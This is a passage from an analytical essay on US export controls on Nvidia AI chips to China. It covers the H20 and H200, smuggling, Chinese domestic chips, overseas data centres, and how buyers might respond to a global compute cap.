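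That leaves the A100, A800, H100, H800, H20 and a few others. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the code can't narrow the list further, so the case for the H20 depends on the README.

A copy of the README that Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, made on 13 November 2024 does not support the claim. Tencent says there that it tested fine-tuning on H20s, and that full fine-tuning needs at least 32 chips. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model with a modest amount of extra data, and 32 H20s are far too few to train a model of this size from scratch. Tencent also says that running the model at 16 bits takes 16 H800s or H20s. Neither the README nor Tencent's model card, *Hunyuan Large*, names the chips used for the original training. An earlier version of the README may have been worded differently.

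The scripts have a similar weakness. Tencent published them so other developers could fine-tune the model, so they may not match the software or chips Tencent used for its own training run.

The Hunyuan-Large README gives the model's speed on 8 and 16 H20s, so Tencent certainly had some. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that Tencent installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. This makes it more plausible that Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s, but doesn't establish it. Tencent could also have used H800s bought before October 2023, or other restricted chips. Gupta and colleagues found A100s and H100s listed in the documents for two other models they attribute to Tencent.

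### Most H20s probably served users

Reports on the H20 mostly describe it as a chip for inference. The Institute for Progress calls it "optimized for AI inference" while warning about its use in training. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* says the chip's fast memory makes it well suited to inference, and reports that orders from ByteDance and Tencent jumped after DeepSeek released its models. Companies could download and run those models without a large training run of their own, so the timing suggests they wanted the chips for inference.

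In 2026, Tencent's *Hy3 preview*, the guide to a model with 295 billion weights, still advised anyone serving the model on eight GPUs to use the H20-3e or another chip with large memory. The H20-3e is a version of the H20 with more memory.

None of these sources gives a count of H20s by use, so "most" is a judgement based on what companies and analysts describe. Training and inference have also become harder to distinguish. Developers train reasoning models partly by having them generate huge numbers of sample answers and rewarding the good ones. An H20 that generates these answers is doing inference while helping to train a model. Zhao and colleagues note that inference speed is a critical bottleneck in this kind of training.

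### Does better software make thresholds futile?

Gupta and colleagues argue that a limit on a chip's speed controls only part of what a developer can do, because better software keeps reducing the computation a model needs. Mixture-of-experts designs do less arithmetic per token. Training partly in 16-bit numbers can be up to 2.5 times as fast as using 32-bit numbers throughout. Software can also split a model across the memory of many chips, and the H20's 96 GB makes this easier. Nvidia also has a strong incentive to make a new chip just below each new threshold, so regulators have to keep responding to new chips. Gupta and colleagues would rather the US government create benchmarks for dangerous uses and regularly test what developers can achieve on limited hardware.

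*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.8 million GPU-hours with the 30.84 million H100-hours Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model that performed about as well or worse. It concludes that even the most effective hardware controls can't completely stop progress in the countries they target. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says export controls will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because of smuggling but also because AI has outgrown a policy centred on hardware.

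*Whack-a-Chip* understates how much weaker the H20 is than the H100. Gupta and colleagues rely on the benchmark Wccftech reported and say the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its peak arithmetic speed is 15% of the H100's.

The DeepSeek comparison is better evidence, but most of the elevenfold gap comes from the design of the models. Zhao and colleagues put training at 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, nearly ten times as many. Some observers doubted DeepSeek's figures, but *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) suggests that they are plausible. Its formulas use scaling laws, the rules of thumb that relate a model's size to the data and computation it needs, and predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3. DeepSeek therefore needed about as much computing power as scaling laws predict for its design, which others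 could also choose.

The main objection to the futility argument is that software gains also help developers with better chips. A technique that halves the computation needed to train a model halves it on an H100 as well as on an H20. A company with six times as much computing power as another keeps that advantage after both adopt the technique, and can use it to train a larger model or run more experiments. Such techniques also spread quickly. DeepSeek published its methods and released several of its software tools. Bfloat16 came from Google, and DeepSpeed, the library in Tencent's scripts, came from Microsoft.

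DeepSeek's workarounds for the slow link are an exception. They help a company with H800s much more than one with H100s, so they narrowed the gap between the two chips. This is probably the main reason the 2022 limit did so little harm. A company can rearrange its traffic to cope with a shortage of interconnect bandwidth, but doing so doesn't give an H20 more arithmetic units.

The published figures for a training run also leave out most of what it takes to produce a model. DeepSeek says its $5.576 million figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes the cost of owning the cluster, whose 2,048 H800s would come to about $61 million at $30,000 each. DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier version of the model during the final run, partly because it had tested each technique on smaller models first.

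In one of those tests, DeepSeek checked that 8-bit training was accurate enough by training models of two sizes on about a trillion tokens and comparing the results with 16-bit training. At V3's efficiency, one run at the larger size would take about 110,000 GPU-hours. The comparison needs at least two runs, so checking this one design choice would have taken about 8% as many GPU-hours as the final run. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many ideas it tested and dropped. A company with few chips can concentrate them on one final run, but it has to test fewer ideas beforehand.

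If the threshold is meant to stop Chinese developers from ever reaching a certain level of capability, Gupta and colleagues are probably right that better software will eventually get them there on weaker chips. But if it is meant to keep them behind developers with better chips, software that both groups can use does little to defeat it.

### What Chinese developers say about their hardware

Zhao and colleagues, engineers at DeepSeek, write that the network they designed for V3 could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000. They call the H800's reduced NVLink rate a challenge for demanding work. In 2024 remarks quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

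These statements concern the number of chips as well as their quality. Once the H800 became illegal to export, DeepSeek could no longer legally buy more from Nvidia, so a per-chip threshold also limited the size of its H800 cluster.

By 2026 Chinese AI companies were complaining about a shortage of computing power for serving users as much as for training. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that Chinese AI executives say computing power is the only bottleneck on their ability to compete globally. It also takes DeepSeek's frequent reports of degraded service as a sign that the company has too few chips for inference. Asia Society favours tighter controls and reports the executives' views second-hand, and a service can slow down for other reasons. Its account still fits the way these companies used the H20, because serving users around the world depends more on having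 many adequate chips than on having the best ones.

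## What happened when the best permitted chip was withdrawn, and when a better one was offered?

In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20, and Chinese companies lost about $10 billion worth of chips that Nvidia had expected to deliver by late July. At the end of the year the US offered them a much better chip, the H200, but few reached mainland China, mainly because the Chinese government would not approve large imports. Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips throughout, but from mid-2025 they needed permission from both governments to buy them. They turned to Chinese chipmakers, smugglers and data centres abroad for what Nvidia could not supply.

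### The H20's withdrawal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, the two qualities that had made it attractive. Nvidia had replaced the A100 and the H800 with similar designs, but this requirement prevented it from doing the same with the H20.

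The results Nvidia (2025) published in May show how much business the notice interrupted. The last column converts the dollar amounts into numbers of chips at $11,400 each, the midpoint of Epoch AI's 2025 price range.

| | $bn | H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in the quarter to 27 April, before the notice | 4.6 | 404,000 |
| Not shipped in that quarter because of the notice | 2.5 | 219,000 |
| Lost from the forecast for the quarter to 27 July | 8.0 | 702,000 |
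| Charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments | 4.5 | |

The second and third rows add up to $10.5 billion, or about 921,000 H20s, nearly two thirds of the number Chinese buyers had received since the chip's launch. Because each H20 is slow, the lost chips amounted to only about 138,000 H100e of peak arithmetic.

Nvidia had planned to ship the last $2.5 billion of H20s in under three weeks, at about twice the daily rate of the weeks before. Those chips would have brought H20 sales for the quarter to $7.1 billion, about equal to the counterfactual of $7.0 billion, and the diversion ratio in dollars would have been about 1 instead of 0.66. Companies were stockpiling ahead of a possible ban, so this overstates their ordinary demand for the H20, but it still suggests that they were not losing interest in the chip when the US withdrew it.

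### The reversal of July 2025

The withdrawal lasted about three months. In mid-July Nvidia said the US government had assured it that H20 licences would be granted. Reuters reported at the end of the month that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, on top of 600,000 to 700,000 in stock. If so, Nvidia expected to sell 900,000 to a million chips, about as many as the April notice had stopped. Huang also agreed to give the US government 15% of Nvidia's revenue from AI chips sold in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

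The Chinese government then discouraged the purchases. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had advised companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work.

Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China in the quarter to late July, and only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October. Before the April notice, it had expected to sell $8 billion worth in a single quarter.

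Beijing's advice is probably the main reason for the collapse, but US licences also took weeks to arrive, and companies that had stockpiled H20s early in the year needed fewer in the autumn. Nvidia blamed both geopolitics and stronger competition in China. H20 sales alone don't show how much each cause mattered. The H200 provides a better test because it was stronger than any chip Chinese companies could previously buy legally from Nvidia.

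### The offer of the H200

The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory. It has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 module, so it counts as one H100e, or 6.7 H20s. It reads memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, 20% faster than the H20. A company that chose the H20 for its memory would therefore gain from switching, and a company that wanted to train models would gain far more.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The rule that followed on 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with a case-by-case review of each application. Financial Express (2026) lists its conditions:

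- exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers;
- shipments to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to US customers for use in the United States;
- Chinese buyers must follow export compliance procedures, including screening;
- an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

The chips come from Taiwan, so the testing requirement means they enter the United States first, where they face a 25% tariff. The volume limit was also new, since earlier rules had set only per-chip thresholds.

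Companies requested 3.4 million chips from December 2025 to May 2026, and the US approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). These figures include AMD's MI325X, a comparable chip. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

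If every approved chip had arrived, Chinese companies would have gained at least 879,000 H100e, more than twice what the A800, H800 and H20 supplied together. The 3.4 million figure is a weaker measure of demand, because applying for a chip costs far less than buying one and companies that expect rationing have reason to ask for more than they need.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries in the released records are labeled "Approved, not shipped". By May 2026 about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

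The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. According to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. The 150,000 approved for Tencent exceeds that limit, perhaps because it includes AMD chips. Keeping the chips in Hong Kong would not help much, because the city can't supply the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

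### How many H200s did Chinese companies get?

Chinese buyers probably got about 100,000 H200s at most by late October 2026. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October for its whole Hopper generation of data-centre chips, which includes the H100, H200 and H20. It did not say how much of that came from the H200. At $25,000 each, Epoch AI's reference price for the H100, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips. A higher price for the H200 would mean fewer.

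Press reports give a similar number. A source in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by early November. If all ten or so licensed companies had obtained that many, the total would be about 100,000.

The same report says that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese import approval. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $15 billion, more than six times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter, and Kessler had said that very few had shipped up to July. Nvidia may not have booked the revenue for most of them, or the two people who gave Reuters the number may have been wrong. The stockpile is therefore poor evidence of purchases, though it is good evidence that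 imports were blocked.

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. In 2024 the H20 brought in about 13% of Nvidia's compute revenue, which was much smaller then.

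The halt is weak evidence of Chinese demand. Jensen Huang had resigned the week before over a relationship with a woman whom US authorities have linked to Chinese intelligence, and Congress was scrutinizing Nvidia's sales to China. One analyst quoted by CBS News thought the company wanted to reassure regulators. Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, but Nvidia did not announce new shipments then.

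### Why so few arrived

Lack of interest does not explain it. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to one of CNA's sources. That is about $112,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, compared with about $31,000 for a $25,000 chip with a 25% tariff. The exact price is uncertain because it comes from one person's account of an unofficial market, but a gap this wide suggests that many buyers could not get the chips legally.

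US licences were not the main obstacle either, at least until November, because the Commerce Department had approved about nine times as many chips as Nvidia appears to have delivered. That leaves the Chinese government as the likely main obstacle. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

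In July, Chinese officials told several companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that they might be allowed to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to The Information. The total could be under 200,000, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. Beijing was apparently open to Nvidia's chips for the work that Chinese chips did worst.

The simplest reading of both episodes is that Chinese companies bought the best permitted chip for as long as their own government let them. From late 2022 to April 2025, Beijing encouraged them to buy Chinese chips but rarely stopped them from buying Nvidia's, and they spent about $22 billion on the A800, H800 and H20. From the summer of 2025, Beijing controlled imports more tightly, and purchases fell to almost nothing even though a better chip was on offer. The earlier sales figures therefore measure how Chinese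 companies buy when only the US government restricts them.

Chinese companies also turned to a less powerful chip. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, an Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list prices. That total is twice what Chinese buyers spent on H20s over that chip's whole life, and the price per card, about $11,700, is close to that of an H20. The orders may not all be filled, since Nvidia delivered only 29% of the $16 billion of H20s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered in early 2025. But they follow the same pattern as the switch from the H800 to the H20.

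Nvidia also planned to start shipping small batches of another chip designed for Chinese customers by the end of 2026, and several had already placed orders, according to Liu in *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip*.

### How far direct spending fell

Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026, the year to 25 January 2026, classifies revenue by the location of each customer's headquarters. That year included the H20's withdrawal but ended before any H200 deliveries.

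| Fiscal year | Customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong ($bn) | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12.3 | 20% |
| 2025 | 25.0 | 19% |
| 2026 | 19.7 | 9% |

Revenue from all other customers rose to 1.86 times its fiscal 2025 level in fiscal 2026. If Chinese customers' spending had grown as fast, it would have reached $46.5 billion, but they spent only 42% of that. The same calculation for fiscal 2025 gives 94%.

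H20 sales fell by more than the total did. They made up about $12.9 billion of the fiscal 2025 total and $4.65 billion of the fiscal 2026 total. Sales of other products to these customers rose from about $12.1 billion to about $15 billion.

As in earlier years, the total includes gaming cards and servers that Chinese makers such as Lenovo sell abroad, so some of that $15 billion never went to China. But if a Chinese company rents chips from a data-centre operator in Singapore, Nvidia counts its revenue from those chips under the operator's country. The series is good evidence that Chinese companies bought less from Nvidia directly, but it can't show how much Nvidia computing power they used.

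### Chinese-made chips

IDC estimates that Chinese suppliers made 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025. It also estimates that Nvidia sold 2.2 million cards there, 55% of the market, which implies a total of 4 million chips, about 1.6 million of them Chinese-made.

The shift continued in 2026. Baptista and Pan give IDC's figures for the first half of the year in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. The table's 2025 figures are calculated from the growth rates they report.

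| AI chips shipped in China | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.21 million | 678,000 | −533,000 |
| Huawei | more than 300,000 | 572,000 | up to +272,000 |
| All suppliers except Nvidia | about 690,000 | 1.33 million | about +640,000 |
| Total | about 1.90 million | 2.01 million | about +100,000 |

Nvidia's share fell to 34% and Huawei's rose to 28%. Alibaba's chip-design unit, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon added another 19% between them.

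Nvidia's rivals in China gained more units than Nvidia lost, but that doesn't establish complete substitution. A unit can be anything from a cheap inference card to a chip for training large models, and the market would have grown anyway. Total units sold in China rose by only about 5% in a year when Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue roughly doubled. Chinese companies replaced the missing cards but did not keep up with the growth in demand elsewhere.

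Limited manufacturing capacity is the main reason they could not. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*. Huawei can partly make up for slower chips by linking more of them, but that uses more of the limited supply. Its CloudMatrix 384 system rivals Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 on some measures, but it costs about $8 million, too much for smaller developers.

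### Can IDC's Nvidia count be reconciled with Epoch's?

Epoch's estimates imply that Chinese buyers got about 476,000 H20s in 2025, excluding those that Nvidia sold to a customer outside China. IDC's figure of 2.2 million is about 1.7 million higher.

Timing could explain some of the gap. Epoch counts a chip when Nvidia sells it, while IDC may count it when a server maker ships the finished machine, in which case IDC's 2025 figure would include some H20s that Nvidia sold in late 2024. But Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold 325,000 H20s in the last quarter of 2024, so even counting all of them in 2025 would leave a gap of about 1.4 million.

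Smuggled chips could explain more of it, but smuggling in 2025 alone is very unlikely to account for 1.7 million cards. IDC did not say whether its Nvidia figure includes chips barred from export to China. Epoch's highest estimate for smuggling is 1.6 million H100 equivalents, which covers every year through 2025, and newer chips each count as more than one H100 equivalent.

The rest is probably cheaper Nvidia cards that Epoch's H20 count leaves out. By IDC's figures, Nvidia shipped nearly a million cards in the second half of 2025 (2.2 million for the year, less 1.21 million in the first half), when it sold almost no H20s to China. It shipped another 678,000 in the first half of 2026, when at most a handful of H200s had arrived. The cards also appear to have been cheaper than H20s on average, because 2.2 million H20s would have cost $25 billion, more than the $19.7 billion that Nvidia earned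 from all Chinese customers in nearly the same period.

Epoch's figure is the better one for H20s because IDC gives no breakdown by product. IDC's is useful for the number of cards of all kinds, but its 41% doesn't measure Chinese suppliers' share of computing power. That share was higher than 41% if IDC's Nvidia total consists largely of weak cards, and lower if it includes many smuggled Blackwell chips.

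### Smuggled chips

Two developments in 2026 strengthen the evidence that smuggling was substantial, but neither narrows Epoch's wide range of estimates for how many chips were smuggled into China through 2025.

In March, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. An eight-chip H200 server sold for roughly $300,000 in China in late 2025, and at that price $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips. The true number depends on which servers were involved, and the charges are not yet proven.

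The Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) reports that on 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China. He did not say how many. He had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling.

Smuggling has not satisfied demand. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) for a Blackwell server, a price that only some of the companies that want these chips can afford.

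### Computing power abroad

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia's best chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in other countries. Since October 2023 the US has restricted chip sales to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China, so renting from foreign operators was easier than owning the machines. Until November 2026, operators in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers.

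Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress projected that this capacity would reach about 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million at the end of 2027.

| Source of computing power | H100e | Period |
|---|---|---|
| A800, H800 and H20 | about 380,000 | Late 2022 to April 2025 |
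| Smuggled chips | 290,000–1.6 million (median 660,000) | Through 2025 |
| Licensed Hopper sales | up to about 96,000 | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| Overseas data centres | about 1 million | Projected for the end of 2026 |

The first three rows count chips sold or smuggled over a period, and the last counts capacity at one date. Even so, by late 2026 Chinese companies could probably use more Nvidia computing power abroad than all the permitted chips had ever given them at home. If the 1 million H100e abroad is 30% of their total, Chinese companies have about 3.3 million H100e, of which 2.3 million is in China. The two estimates come from different analysts, so the total is rough.

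The US then moved to close this route with rules announced on 16 November. They prohibit data centres outside the United States from supplying significant computing power to Chinese clients without a licence, and extend licence requirements for chips to five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

Reactions to the rules also indicate how much Chinese companies relied on renting. Tencent's president said reduced access could slow development of a future Hunyuan model, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data centre plans. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance.

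The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. That is two to three times what all customers headquartered in China spent with Nvidia in fiscal 2026. Some of the forecast loss presumably comes from customers in Southeast Asia who don't serve Chinese companies, so the forecast is an upper limit on this kind of Chinese demand. Kress said Nvidia's total revenue would not suffer, because other customers were waiting for the chips.

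### Do bans build up Nvidia's rivals?

Huang has repeatedly argued that US export limits forced an American company to give up a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei. On this view, every chip Huawei sells in Nvidia's place helps fund its next design and gives programmers a reason to write software for its hardware, so a ban delays China briefly but strengthens Huawei as a competitor.

The timing of Huawei's growth is consistent with this. Its shipments rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 a year later, after the H20 had been withdrawn. A scholar who advises the Chinese government on AI policy told The Straits Times that China would rather see the US limits as a window to develop its own industry. Kessler made a similar case for selling the H200, saying that controlled sales would strengthen American technology.

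Nvidia did not win back the Chinese market when the US let it return. The US allowed H20 sales again in July 2025 and H200 sales in January 2026, but Beijing kept most of the chips out both times. A government that wants its companies to use domestic chips will favour Huawei whether or not the US allows exports. Beijing was already telling companies to buy Chinese chips in 2024, when they could buy as many H20s as they wanted.

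Nvidia's defenders can argue that the US bans hardened this policy. In early 2024, Alibaba and Tencent were wary of building on the H20 because the US might cut off sales, as it did in April 2025. Chinese officials could have the same worry about the H200. The record can't show what Beijing would have done if the US had never imposed limits.

Whether keeping Nvidia out raised Huawei's sales in 2025 and 2026 depends mainly on whether Huawei had chips that it could not otherwise sell. If it was already selling everything that its manufacturers could produce, a ban on Nvidia could not have raised its sales in the short run. SMIC's full order books and the year-long waits suggest that it was, at least by late 2026. Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period, because a guaranteed home market makes it safer to invest in new factories. Those factories also need foreign equipment, and a bill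 before Congress, the MATCH Act, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their controls on selling it to China.

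## Would buyers behave the same way under a global cap?

Buyers would behave only partly the same way under a global cap. If governments limited the speed of each chip worldwide, most buyers would probably move to weaker chips, as Chinese companies did, but for the first year or two factories could not make enough of them to replace the lost computing performance. A limit on the number of chips would instead push buyers towards the most powerful chips available. A limit on total computing performance would leave the fewest substitutes, though buyers would still look for whatever the measure left out.

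No government has imposed a global cap on AI chips, so these predictions are partly theory. Some can be tested against Chinese chip purchases, and others against economists' studies of limits on cars.

### How China's position differed

The export limits applied to one region. Factories kept making the best chips for everyone else, Chinese companies paid roughly world prices for the chips they could buy, and they could rent chips abroad that they could not import. A global cap would change all three conditions.

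Factory capacity matters because an H20 uses as much silicon as an H100 and more memory (96 GB to the H100's 80), but does only 15% of the arithmetic. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) points out that weaker chips use the same scarce inputs as the best ones: advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory, and packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Huang put Nvidia's sales of Hopper chips outside China at 4 million. By that figure, the H20s sold to China were about a quarter of all Hopper chips sold and supplied about 5% of their total arithmetic. Either buyers elsewhere got fewer chips as a result, or suppliers had capacity to spare.

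In the Institute for Progress's scenarios for selling China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, the effect of the sales depends on spare manufacturing capacity. Suppose China bought 26% of the chips Nvidia planned to make in 2026. The United States would end up with 4.0 times China's computing power if factories could make extra chips to meet the demand, and 3.3 times if they could not.

Under a global cap on powerful chips, chipmakers could use the freed production capacity to make weaker ones. But if the cap applied to production capacity itself, measured in wafers or memory, the H20 would be one of the most wasteful ways to use the allowance.

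Prices would also change. Chinese buyers accounted for about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre sales, too small a share to set the world price. Nvidia sold them the H20 for about half the price of an H100, although the H20 reportedly cost more to make. Nvidia could accept a thin margin in China while it earned high margins elsewhere. A global cap would apply in every market, so Nvidia would have less reason to discount the weaker chip.

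A global cap would also raise the price of the capped chips, which would make weaker chips more attractive. H20s supply arithmetic at about $80,000 per H100e, so a buyer who needs arithmetic would pay up to about $80,000 for a scarce H100 before switching to H20s, or more once server costs are included. Chinese companies never had that choice legally, because Nvidia could not sell them an H100 at any price. The nearest evidence is the unofficial market for H200 servers, where asking prices roughly tripled in a year.

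A global cap would end renting abroad as a way around the limits, along with most smuggling. Smugglers took chips from an unrestricted supply outside China. Under the cap, they could only redistribute chips that already counted towards the limit, unless a factory produced chips in secret. Buyers would have fewer alternatives to permitted chips, which should raise the diversion ratio.

Buyers might also want fewer chips under a global cap, because their rivals would be short of computing power too. Chinese developers had to compete with American companies that faced no limit, which gave them a reason to pay nearly three times as much for each unit of arithmetic. It is unknown how much of the demand for AI chips comes from this kind of competition, so the net effect of these differences on substitution is uncertain. Of these differences, only the shortage of factory capacity can be roughly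 measured.

### What each kind of cap would count

Governments could limit the speed of each chip, the number of chips, the wafers or silicon used to make them, or their total processing performance (TPP). The table shows how these limits would affect three Nvidia chips. The B300, Nvidia's best Blackwell chip, contains two dies in one package, while the other two chips contain one each.

| Chip | Arithmetic per chip (H100e) | Arithmetic per die (H100e) | Memory bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Memory bandwidth per H100e (TB/s) |
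|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 26.7 |
| H100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| B300 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 8.0 | 2.1 |

A limit on chips or dies favours the B300, while a limit on total arithmetic favours the H20 for buyers who mainly need memory bandwidth. The B300's rating of 3.8 times an H100 is based on TPP. On 16-bit arithmetic alone, it is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, according to Epoch AI's figures.

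### A per-chip threshold

Chinese purchases provide a direct test of this form of cap. Nvidia designed each new chip to fall just within the limit, and the H20 replaced more than half of the lost spending but only about a fifth of the lost arithmetic capacity.

Carmakers respond to thresholds in much the same way. Sallee and Slemrod (2010), in *Car Notches*, studied the US Gas Guzzler Tax, which rises in steps as a car's fuel economy falls. The tax was $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4. Economists call such a step a notch. Sallee and Slemrod found significantly more cars just on the lower-tax side of each step than a smooth distribution would produce. When Canada introduced similar taxes and rebates in 2007, apparently without warning, carmakers modified models that were close to a threshold. The version published in 2012 reports the same behaviour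 around the rounded fuel-economy figures on car labels, which carry no tax.

The effect of a cap depends on how much a product must change to get to the favourable side of the threshold. A car at 14.4 miles per gallon needs almost no change to reach a tax threshold at 14.5, so the tax saves almost no fuel there. Similarly, Nvidia slowed the link between chips for the A800 but didn't reduce its arithmetic speed. The H20 was also just below a threshold, but its arithmetic speed was 85% lower than the H100's.

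Nvidia's designs for China may understate how far chipmakers would adapt their chips to a global cap. Sallee and Slemrod found that cars with higher sales were more likely to fall on the favourable side of a policy threshold, as would be expected if redesigning a car has a fixed cost. China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's compute revenue in 2024, and Nvidia served that market by cutting down an existing chip. A global threshold would give every chipmaker reason to design the best legal chip from scratch.

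A chip designed to stay under a global cap might be small, judging by the US rule of October 2023. That rule limits performance density only for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. A chip just under 1,600 with the H100's density of about 19 would need a die of only about 82 square millimetres. Ten of them would match an H100 and use the same total silicon, so the maker would not have to waste most of a large die, as Nvidia did with the H20.

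Buyers who replaced each chip with two weaker ones would spend more on networking and servers. The Institute for Progress considered a training cluster in which two B30As replace each B300, with each B30A expected to have half the performance at about half the price. It estimated that networking costs would double, server costs would rise by a tenth and energy costs would fall slightly, making the whole cluster about 24% more expensive.

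Under the same assumptions, replacing each chip with ten small ones would raise the cluster's cost to roughly 2.7 times the original, even if only networking costs rose. Networking is 19% of the original cost and grows in proportion to the number of chips. The result is close to the 2.9 times that Chinese buyers paid per H100e for H20s. The estimate is probably too high, because a small chip needs less network capacity than a large one. Nobody has tested this design on the market, but the estimate suggests that a worldwide threshold would need to apply its density limit to small chips too.

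A strict limit on performance density could let makers move weaker chips to older factories and keep the newest factories for other products. A chip allowed only about a seventh of the H100's performance density does not need the newest production process. The Institute for Progress puts transistor density at 141 million per square millimetre on TSMC's 5-nanometre process and 114 million on its older 7-nanometre process.

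If a global cap were extended to weaker chips, regulators would have more factories to watch. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, argues that tracking chips from the factory to the data centre would remain effective, but that controls on factories would become less effective because weaker chips are simpler to make and a secret plant becomes feasible.

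A threshold on single chips also doesn't stop buyers from combining weaker ones. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 proposed hardware controls and notes that export limits rely on someone being able to prevent such pooling but provide no means of doing so. The H20 purchases support this. High cost and a shortage of good chips restrained Chinese companies, but the rule did not limit how many H20s they could connect.

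### A limit on the number of chips

A cap on the number of chips would make each chip more powerful. In May 1981 the Japanese government agreed to restrict car exports to the United States, and its trade ministry gave each carmaker a fixed share of the total. Feenstra (1984), in *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81*, compared the year before the restraint with the first year under it. The number of Japanese cars imported fell by 9%, but their total value rose by 7% because the average price rose by 17%.

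Part of that increase came from scarcity, and the rest came from better cars. To separate the two, Feenstra estimated how much of a car's price came from its size, horsepower and other features, and compared Japanese models with small American cars that faced no limit. Quality accounted for about two thirds of the extra price rise. The Toyota Cressida and the Datsun 810 Maxima, two of the most expensive models, were among those that improved and gained sales.

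The mechanism is simple arithmetic. A binding limit on numbers adds about the same dollar amount to the price of every unit, which is a smaller percentage of an expensive product than of a cheap one. Suppose a permit to sell one AI chip cost $30,000:

- An H100 would go from $25,000 to $55,000, an increase of 120%.
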